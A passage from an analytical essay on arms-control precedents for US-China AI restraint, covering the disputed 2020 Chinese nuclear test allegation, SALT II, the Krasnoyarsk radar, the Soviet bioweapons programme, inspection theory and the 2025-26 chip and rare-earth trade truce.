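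American officials have long suspected Russia and China of such tests. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, told NPR that the two governments may think the treaty permits small chain reactions as long as the explosion is not too big. If so, they might believe they are observing a limit that Washington thinks they have broken. Lipson's warning about vague agreements applies here, even though every signatory supposedly accepts a limit of zero.

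A government can also hide a larger test by decoupling it, which means setting off the bomb in a big underground cavity. The hot gas has room to expand, so it pushes on the walls more gently than it would on tightly packed rock. In the best recorded case, in a salt dome, decoupling made an explosion look 70 times smaller. The National Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang. A 300-tonne explosion there would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. The method is risky for the country using it, because its engineers cannot be sure how well a cavity will muffle the explosion. It also becomes harder with larger bombs, which need larger cavities.

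### An order to test and an accusation

On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War, his administration's name for the Pentagon, to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear warheads. Some people expected nuclear explosions, while others thought Trump meant missile tests. Later remarks by the vice president and the defence secretary did not make clear which he meant.

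Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno gave a clearer explanation on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired. He told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the president had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests (DiNanno (2026), *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said China "has conducted nuclear explosive tests" and had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". He gave one date: "China conducted one such yield producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020." He added that China's armed forces had used decoupling because they knew that such tests broke their commitments. Liang calls the speech the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns" about Chinese activities.

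China's foreign ministry called the US claims "outright lies" on 9 February, according to AFP's *China rejects US claims of secret nuclear tests* (2026). Two days later its spokesman, Lin Jian, called them "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests. He urged Washington to renew the moratorium that the five recognised nuclear powers had observed.

Floyd said in his first statement, also on 6 February, that the network "did not detect any event consistent with" a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, argued that this fully demonstrated the accusation was groundless, according to *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The finding did not demonstrate this, because Floyd's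 statement also put the network's detection threshold at 500 tonnes, and the test the Americans described might have fallen below it.

On 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. On the same day, Floyd (2026) said that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", at 9:18 UTC. The coordinates he gave are about 60 kilometres apart. He said that both events were far below the threshold and that "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence" from this data alone.

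A rough calculation shows how large a test the American claim would imply. For an explosion packed tightly in hard rock, seismologists often use this formula, with the yield in kilotonnes:

**magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log<sub>10</sub>(yield)**

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 5 tonnes. If a cavity in rock had muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would be about 110 to 220 tonnes. The formula is uncertain for such small events, but the American account is at least internally consistent. The calculation cannot show that an explosion took place, because a small earthquake could have the same magnitude.

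Independent experts could not settle the matter. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR, which Liang quotes, found the strong compressional waves expected from an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake can look similar when the evidence comes mainly from one good station, and said it could not "confirm or refute" the allegation. Lewis found no sign of an explosion in public seismic data. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reported that the think tank CSIS saw no unusual activity in satellite images of Lop Nur. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) listed the remaining possibilities: the event was too small for the network to detect, analysts missed it, or it never happened. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted that no other government had confirmed the claim.

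The public evidence is too weak to show that China conducted a nuclear test. Seismic records cannot show what Chinese officers knew about their commitments, so DiNanno's claim presumably rests partly on secret intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. The US government also had a motive to conclude that China had tested, because Trump had announced American tests three months before his officials alleged a specific Chinese one.

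If the treaty were in force, signatories could ask for an on-site inspection, but until all 44 required countries ratify it, the CTBTO can only hold practice inspections. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in one in Namibia, with one team playing the inspectors and another the country under inspection.

### What the United States did next

Yeaw said the United States would return to testing on an "equal basis" and would not stay at "an intolerable disadvantage". He ruled out a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere and left the timing to Trump. As of early October 2026, the United States was not known to have resumed nuclear testing, according to CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

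Small American tests would change the limit from no tests to small tests, even if they only matched what China had done. The governments would then have to agree on how small the tests must be. China and Russia could also cite an American test as a reason for larger ones of their own.

The two governments have instead started discussing how to check for small tests. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that Chinese and American officials met quietly during 2026 to discuss the accusation. A CNN source said that the Chinese side first suggested visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, and that Washington would also discuss visits to test sites. Former American officials suspected that Beijing might only want a good atmosphere before a summit. The United States was also drafting a proposal to verify that nobody conducts small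 tests at nuclear sites.

Around the end of September, American scientists set off 16 tonnes of ordinary explosives in a tunnel in Nevada. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described the aim as learning to spot the kind of test that China allegedly conducted. The three-power declaration of 19 November set no limits on nuclear weapons, and by then the United States and China had announced no agreement on site visits.

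In his Geneva speech, DiNanno quoted the strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote in 1961 that what matters after a violation is its political and military consequences. The halt looks weak by that standard, since the public accusation came more than five years after the alleged test and China has suffered little beyond bad publicity. But the slow, mild response has so far preserved the halt, while immediate American tests would probably have ended it over evidence that independent experts could not confirm.

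### Whether fear of war kept the halt

The history of nuclear testing offers little direct evidence that fear of a full-scale war makes rivals accept limits. The United States and the Soviet Union feared nuclear war throughout the Cold War and still tested for decades. The United States stopped in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the danger seemed to be fading. China tested twice in the summer of 1996, months after the United States had sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan during a crisis. Governments also threaten to respond to a test by testing their own weapons, rather than by going to war.

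A simpler explanation is that neither side needed to test. This fits the United States well but China less well, because China has less test data and is developing new warheads. China would have more reason to test if it did not expect the United States and Russia to respond with tests of their own. The expectation that others would test in return therefore probably restrains China more than it restrains the United States.

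The warheads both countries already have and the prospect of tests by others explain the halt more directly than fear of war does. Fear of war may have lowered the value of testing, since a slightly better warhead is worth little if neither side can win a nuclear war. But both governments spend heavily on new nuclear weapons, so they plainly do not think improvements are worthless.

This makes the halt an encouraging but limited precedent for AI. Under the repeated-game condition, restraint in testing could survive slow and imperfect detection because cheating brought little extra gain. But neither Washington nor Beijing thinks its AI is good enough yet, and a secret advance in AI might be worth far more than a secret 200-tonne nuclear explosion.

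## Soviet and American arms limits, kept and broken

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit weapons they wanted far more than China and the United States now want nuclear tests. Three of their agreements from the 1970s fared very differently. Both sides mostly kept to the ceilings in SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear forces that the US Senate never ratified. The ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, lasted for thirty years although the Soviet Union broke it. The Soviet Union joined a ban on biological weapons while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Both governments feared a nuclear war throughout, so that fear cannot explain the difference.

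### SALT II

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Its main ceilings were the same for both countries, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*.

| What the ceiling covered | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Launchers for long-range missiles, plus heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 |
| Launchers for multi-warhead missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
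| Launchers for multi-warhead missiles | 1,200 |
| Launchers for multi-warhead missiles on land | 820 |

Each side monitored the other's compliance with satellites and other intelligence equipment. The treaty banned deliberate concealment, but it did not provide for inspections or set a penalty for a breach.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II. He promised to respect the treaty's limits as long as Moscow did, and Brezhnev made a similar promise. Ronald Reagan's administration announced in 1981 that it would not ratify the treaty, but Reagan renewed Carter's promise the next year, leaving SALT II as an informal limit.

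The promise affected what both sides did. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* reported that the United States scrapped ageing Poseidon submarines to make room under the limits for new weapons. An aide to Senator Dale Bumpers, who wanted to keep the limits, said the Soviet Union had dismantled more than 500 missiles and bombers to comply, and the United States had dismantled 48, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*.

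In January 1984, the two governments began publicly accusing each other of violations. The most serious American complaint concerned the SS-25 missile. SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM, and Washington said the SS-25 was the Soviet Union's second. Moscow replied that it was only a modernised version of an older missile, the SS-13, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

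The answer depended partly on how much weight the missile could carry, because a modernised missile could differ from the original by no more than 5 percent. American analysts worked out the weight from telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends during a test flight. The Soviet Union was encrypting much of its telemetry, which Washington called another violation. Moscow complained in turn that the United States was evading the treaty by putting new medium-range missiles in Europe.

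They also disagreed about the overall ceiling. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* said Soviet forces exceeded the ceiling of 2,250 launchers and bombers by at least 250. But the Soviet Union had 2,504 when it signed, and the treaty never came into force. Moscow could therefore argue that it had promised not to add to its forces but did not yet have to cut them. In November 1986, a Defense Department paper attached to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* listed the excess as a violation. The Los Angeles Times reported that same week that the administration had made no such charge.

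On 27 May 1986, Reagan announced that SALT II would no longer determine the size of American forces. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1986), he cited as reasons the SS-25 missile, the encrypted telemetry and a Soviet radar that broke the ABM Treaty. He also disliked SALT II itself, which limited launchers rather than warheads and would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had ratified it. Since 1979, the number of warheads on Soviet missiles had grown from about 7,000 to over 9,000.

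The United States exceeded the 1,320 ceiling on 28 November, when its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles landed at a base in Texas. Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, thought Reagan wanted to please conservatives. Soviet conduct gave Reagan a reason to abandon the limits, but he had never thought they were worth much.

Moscow did not retaliate by abandoning the limits. A Soviet spokesman said that "nothing fatal will happen for our security" and that there was no reason to hurry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SALT Violation Will Hurt Talks, Kremlin Asserts*. On 5 December, the Soviet Union announced it would keep to the limits for the time being. Reagan promised not to deploy more launchers and bombers, or more missile warheads, than the Soviet Union, and Congress restrained spending. At the end of 1989, the United States was only 61 over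 the 1,320 ceiling and the Soviet Union was still under it, the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports. START I, which both countries ratified, replaced SALT II in 1991.

SALT II is good evidence for step 3, because two rivals observed burdensome limits for years without a treaty in force. It also shows that a breach need not end a limit for good, as the formula for repeated dealings assumed. The limits probably did restrain the Soviet Union, since Bumpers cited a CIA estimate that without SALT it would have several thousand more warheads by the mid-1990s. Sceptics can still object that the ceilings demanded little, because the treaty allowed each country 820 land-based multi-warhead missiles when, in 1979, the United States had 550 and the Soviet Union about 600.

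### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country to defend only two sites against long-range missiles, and from 1974 only one, with at most 100 interceptors. It kept both vulnerable to retaliation. Unlike SALT II, it was legally binding, but no court could enforce it.

Fear of nuclear war was only one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their arms. Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that governments negotiate for disarmament, for stability and for advantage over a rival, and that Nixon's negotiators combined these aims. Cameron argues in *What History Can Teach* (2020) that the search for strategic stability does not fully explain Cold War arms control. In his account, the superpowers also used it to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because they worried these challenges could lead to war between them.

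A radar that gives warning of an attack can also help guide interceptors, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outwards. In 1983, American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, facing across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty and compared its size to an Egyptian pyramid. The Soviet Union agreed to demolish it.

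The radar never operated. Washington could be patient because it found the building years before anyone could use it. It kept to the treaty, complained for six years, and refused to complete a new treaty on strategic arms while the radar stood. That refusal was the kind of penalty step 5 requires, large enough to matter to Moscow and small enough for Washington to carry out.

The ABM Treaty ended in June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal. He withdrew to build defences against states such as North Korea, not because of the earlier Soviet breach.

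### The secret biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

By then, Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on vaccines and other civilian products. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people, and the whole biological weapons programme, including military laboratories, about 60,000. By his account, one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months of war. Other specialists doubt some of Alibek's claims about particular weapons, but later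 histories confirm that the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

The first public sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Reagan's government formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and he repeated the charge in 1987, according to the American Presidency Project's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*. But the United States could not prove the violation and did not know how large the programme was.

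It learned this from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention came into force. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that year that the programme had existed.

The British and American governments at first raised Pasechnik's evidence with Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly to avoid weakening him or endangering other agreements. This fits a complaint by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American research organisation, that the US government is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations. The complaint fits SALT II less well, because Reagan publicised Soviet violations for years and then exceeded the treaty's limits himself.

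With the payoffs used earlier for repeated dealings, if cheating takes 14 years to detect, a government has reason to keep the agreement only if it values next year's payoffs at least about 95 percent as much as this year's, and few governments are that patient.

Even quick detection might not have stopped the Soviet programme, because the United States had little to threaten in return. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed the American stockpile, and his successors did not want to rebuild it. A Soviet leader who broke the ban therefore risked embarrassment and the loss of other agreements, but probably not a biological arms race with the United States.

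Without inspections, the United States also could not show that it was keeping the ban. Alibek wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. Some Soviet scientists may have thought they were only keeping up with the United States.

### What inspectors have to see

Inspections could have shortened the delay, but governments often refuse them even when they have nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments refuse because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn things that help their own government attack or win an arms race.

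In their model, one state can secretly try to arm and the other tries to detect this. In each period, an attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. Let S be the total that an agreement saves the two sides by avoiding war or an arms race, and let G be how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if its rival punishes it. As before, d is the weight on the next period. An agreement can deter cheating only if:

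**d × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ d × λ × G − k**

The left side is the most a cheat can lose if its breach is discovered, either because the attempt succeeds or because the rival detects it. The right side is the cheat's expected gain. Suppose d is 0.9, k is 0.1, S is 1 and G is 5.5. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the rival must detect it at least 38 percent of the time. If the chance is 20 percent, the required detection rate rises to about 99 percent. Monitoring that works well against a slow build-up can therefore be nearly useless against a fast one.

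A state that opens its bases and factories can raise τ, but it may also reveal where to strike. An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of access deters cheating and is still safe for the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman find that if access revealed nothing useful to an attacker, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Their finding assumes that inspectors with enough access can detect any breach, which is doubtful for AI.

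The historical cases fit the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could see a battleship in a dockyard years before it sailed. They agreed to no such limits on aircraft or armies. Britain resisted the inspections those limits would have required, partly because inspectors would have seen how few military supplies it had.

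Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and this contributed to the war in 2003.

Better procedures can solve part of the problem of inspections exposing military secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on medium-range missiles, until its officials realised what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories. For the 1987 treaty, American officials devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

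### Missiles, pathogens and AI

Some technologies make this trade-off much harder than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 weapons technologies in *Dual Use Deception* and identified two properties that matter. Inspectors must look more closely when military use is hard to tell from civilian use, and they might learn more of a country's other secrets when the technology is deeply embedded in its armed forces and economy.

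Outsiders struggle to tell whether nuclear technology is for civilian or military use, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has few uses, so inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's forces, and many states accept them. Vaynman and Volpe found that arms control has the worst prospects where military use is hard to recognise and the technology is widespread. This group includes modern biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and, since about 1970, space technology. The only arms control agreement they found in this group was the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider badly flawed because nobody could verify compliance.

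| | Long-range missiles | Pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling military from civilian use | Easy since about 1970, when missile silos no longer looked like space launch sites | Hard, because vaccine research and weapons work use the same microbes and equipment | Hard, because the same system may do both kinds of work |
| Place in the armed forces and economy | Few uses | Few military uses, many in medicine and industry | Many uses in both, and spreading |
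| What inspectors might learn | Little about other forces, though factory visits are riskier | Trade secrets and defences against disease weapons | Military plans, software and trade secrets |
| Result so far | Several agreements, at first without inspections | A ban without inspections and a huge secret breach | No binding US-Chinese limit |

The two theories differ on why missile limits became possible. An attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, while the first SALT talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe note that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet launch sites by 1962 but could not tell which rockets were weapons, because the space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities. Once the Soviet Union put its missiles in silos, they looked different from space rockets. Better satellites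 and more recognisable missiles probably both helped, and neither change clearly has an equivalent in AI yet.

Vaynman and Volpe predict "insurmountable challenges" for AI arms control. Any sign that a system has a military purpose may lie deep in its code, and governments will not want foreign inspectors to read that code. They base this forecast on only five other technologies. Their study also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as AI often does.

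The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives more reason for hope. Chemicals are used throughout the civilian economy, yet governments agreed to inspections after industry pressed for limits on them to protect its trade secrets. But those inspections put fewer other military secrets at risk than AI inspections would, because chemical weapons had few military uses and armies are adopting AI for many. An AI agreement might reduce this problem by having inspectors check large computing sites instead of code. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI rather than what they possess. Harmful use is easier to see than possession, but other states could respond only after the damage was done.

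### Whether a secret breach would matter

Fear of nuclear war did not by itself stop Soviet leaders from breaking the biological weapons ban on a huge scale, where cheating was hard to see. They also built the Krasnoyarsk radar, a breach that was easy to see, but its visibility gave Washington time to have it undone. Three agreements are too few to prove that detection made the difference, especially since the United States had no biological programme of its own to bargain with.

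Supporters of the argument can reply, largely correctly, that the Soviet breach did not upset the overall balance. Soviet germ weapons could have killed huge numbers of people, but so could Soviet nuclear weapons, and no pathogen could have stopped American submarines from retaliating. In the earlier formula, q, the probability that the victim could still retaliate, stayed close to 1 throughout the 14 years, so steps 1 and 2 held even though step 5 failed completely.

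Unlike the Soviet programme, a secret breach of an AI agreement could upset the balance if AI could threaten the victim's ability to respond. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike suggest that the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons would probably survive. But a state with much better AI might still break into its rival's computer networks or develop new weapons faster, and nuclear threats would be a poor response to either. AI also improves quickly, so a breach that went unnoticed for one or two years could matter more than the Soviet programme did in 14 years.

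## The truce over chips and rare earths

Since October 2025, the United States and China have kept a truce in a trade war that was hurting both of them. Each government published its own list of what the two had promised, but they signed no treaty. Each has kept enough of its promises for the truce to survive, mainly because the other can withhold something its industries need. Washington controls advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and Beijing controls rare earths. A cut in rare earth exports is also much easier to notice than the Soviet germ weapons programme was, because China's customs office publishes export figures every month.

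### What each side can withhold

The American controls date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of chipmaking equipment. The department tightened them a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the department stopped judging chips by how fast they exchange data with each other and began to use performance density, which is roughly computing power per unit of chip area. It also restricted more of the machines for making chips below 16 nanometres, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese rules. Washington needs those two allies because their companies make some of the machines that China finds hardest to replace.

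Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in small, powerful magnets for electric motors, wind turbines and missile guidance systems. Many countries have the ore, but China does about 90% of the world's refining and makes most of the magnets.

China's export controls do damage faster than American chip controls. In April 2025, Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets. In May, Chinese companies shipped only 46.4 tonnes of magnets to the United States, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). By August, monthly shipments had recovered to about 590 tonnes, more than twelve times as much. A carmaker that runs out of magnets has to stop its production line, whereas a cut in chip supplies does harm only gradually. In this respect, losing magnets resembles Japan's loss of oil in 1941 more closely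 than losing chips does.

Neither country can soon replace what it lacks. Analysts cited by MiningMX think Western efforts to build other supply chains are still years from success. Polaris Market Research's *Rare Earth Permanent Magnets Market to Reach USD 39.23 Billion by 2034* (2026) forecasts that sales from outside China will grow by 10.85 percent a year and the whole market by 6.7 percent. At those rates, suppliers outside China would increase their market share by only about two fifths between 2025 and 2034, for example from 10 percent to 14 percent. The forecast comes from a company that sells market reports and is rather hopeful, but even if it is right, American factories will depend on China for a long time.

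Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that analysts expect much more investment in Chinese chips, especially by Huawei. Washington has tried to limit the market for these chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). It is uncertain how soon Chinese chips can match Nvidia's, because that depends on machines that China cannot buy and has not yet learned to build.

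### From the tariffs to Busan

President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods soon after returning to office in January 2025, and Beijing responded with its own tariffs and then with the rare-earth licences. Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* reports that tariffs were heading towards 150 percent before the two governments paused the escalation. IANS's *China extends suspension of 24 pc tariffs on US imports, port fees* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund finding that Chinese exports to the United States fell by 22 percent and American exports to China by 25 percent between February 2025 and January 2026.

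The pause nearly collapsed that autumn. In late September, Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. On 9 October, Beijing announced far wider controls covering more rare earths, the equipment for processing them, and certain foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent. A factory in Germany might have needed a Chinese licence to ship a motor to Ohio. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign products made with American technology. Trump then threatened an extra 100 percent tariff.

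Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the October controls and its retaliatory tariffs. It would also buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of the year and at least 25 million in each of the next three. The United States would take 10 percentage points off the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl, and suspend the blacklist extension and its fees on Chinese ships for a year. Each side kept a 10 percent tariff on the other's goods and left a further 24 percent suspended, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate*.

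Both governments kept their most useful controls. The United States made no promises about its limits on advanced chips. The White House claimed that China's new general licences meant the "de facto removal" of the mineral controls China had imposed since 2023, but Beijing still requires licences for the seven rare earths and magnets it restricted in April 2025. Most of what the two sides gave up came from the newest round of measures, which had barely taken effect. Returning to the position before that round was an obvious stopping place, of the kind Schelling thought rivals could find.

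At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), China also agreed to address American shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and to buy at least $17 billion of other farm goods a year until 2028, with a smaller amount for the rest of 2026. The consultancy Trivium China (2026) thought the boards might matter most, because officials could use them to settle disputes without a summit. It called rare earths "the real test case".

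The Board of Trade covers only "non-sensitive" goods, which leaves out advanced chips. In Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to seek lower tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction and extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. The board did not hold its first meeting until 13 November, by video. Trump and Xi were expected to discuss a longer extension of the truce at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

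### What each side has delivered

By late 2026, both governments had kept their truce promises to leave measures suspended. China had a worse record on its promises to supply or buy goods.

| Promise | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| China suspends its October 2025 controls | Kept, and extended to 10 January 2027 |
| The United States suspends its blacklist extension and ship fees | Kept, and extended for about two months |
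| China buys 25 million tonnes of soybeans in 2026 | On track |
| China buys other farm goods at a rate of $17 billion a year | Only a fraction bought |
| China restores rare-earth supplies | Magnets to the United States: 512 tonnes in August, 604 in September; rare-earth shipments overall still far below their level before the trade war escalated |

August shipments were 13 percent lower than a year earlier and 20 percent lower than in July. Capital Economics, a research company quoted by MiningMX, blamed slower licence approvals and said China "appears willing to test the limits of the truce". The South Korean correspondent 최 reported in *중 희토류 영구자석 수출 EU·미국 늘리고 일본은 19% 감축* that shipments then rose by 18 percent in September, the month of the Washington summit. Beijing may have approved more licences to improve the mood around the summit. Polaris Market Research offers another explanation,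 that foreign buyers were stockpiling in case the truce lapsed in January.

Washington therefore learns of a fall in shipments within weeks but cannot easily tell whether it is a breach. The September summit made this harder by setting a goal of returning shipments to "appropriate levels" without giving a number. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the phrase from the American account. The detection delay in the earlier formula is short, but a government that notices a change quickly may still not know whether to punish it.

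Holding back supplies has also cost Beijing little. The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026) reports that China's rare earth exports to all countries combined fell 8.7 percent by weight in the first ten months of 2026 from a year earlier, while revenue from them rose 46.4 percent. Revenue per tonne therefore rose about 60 percent, although part of the rise may come from selling a different mix of products. American chip controls, by contrast, reduce American companies' sales. China's threat may therefore be more credible, because it costs less to carry out.

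### Testing the edge

Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says Beijing has learned to deliver what it has promised in steps, so that it has something left to withhold if Washington turns tougher. Schelling recommended dividing a bargain into small instalments when neither party trusts the other, because each then risks little by going first. But this can look like bad faith, because American officials cannot tell whether China is delivering in stages or defaulting. On 6 November, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, asked China for "concrete actions" on farm purchases and minerals, The Business Times reported. Three days later, Beijing extended its suspensions anyway, and Washington did the same.

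The United States has tested the truce in areas its text doesn't cover. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Those companies could not buy the best chips, but they could pay to use them over the internet in data centres abroad. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. In December 2025 the United States had instead loosened its chip controls, when Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a chip less powerful than its best, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

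Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. With cooling, that many chips need roughly one megawatt, a tiny fraction of the data centre capacity Malaysia has built.

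Suppliers must also find out who a data centre's customers are. If the operator refuses to say, the Commerce Department will presume the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and reports every month.

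Accounts differ on whether the rule breaks the truce. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had earlier advised that selling computing power was not an export. The department now maintains that a 2023 rule already banned these rentals, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks. If that claim were right, nothing would have changed since Busan. China's commerce ministry said that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported its threat of unspecified countermeasures "if the US persists".

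The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing's account of that meeting left out the chip restrictions, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* pointed out. Companies that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That gives them until 17 February 2027, five weeks after the truce is due to expire. Washington can still be strict or generous with those licences, and Beijing can wait to see which before deciding how to respond.

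### Standoff, pause or Chinese gain

The truce survived several shocks in 2026. The Supreme Court overturned the emergency tariffs Trump had relied on, the United States went to war with Iran, and Washington put sanctions on buyers of Russian oil, including Chinese ones. He Weiwen, a trade specialist quoted by Global Times, describes economic ties as an "anchor" for the whole relationship. On this reading, the truce is a stable standoff because each government saw in 2025 what the other could do and does not want a repeat.

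Dan Wang, who covers China for the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that Beijing has won strategic room, including on Taiwan and technology, while Washington has gained nothing. China has kept the licensing requirements it imposed in April and has delivered slowly. But the United States avoided the October controls, which would have affected factories all over the world, and American farmers are selling soybeans to China again. Washington also tightened its chip rules in November, and China had announced no retaliation by the time the presidents met. Washington's willingness to extend the truce suggests that it is gaining something, unless Trump wanted the summits for their own sake, as some of his critics believe.

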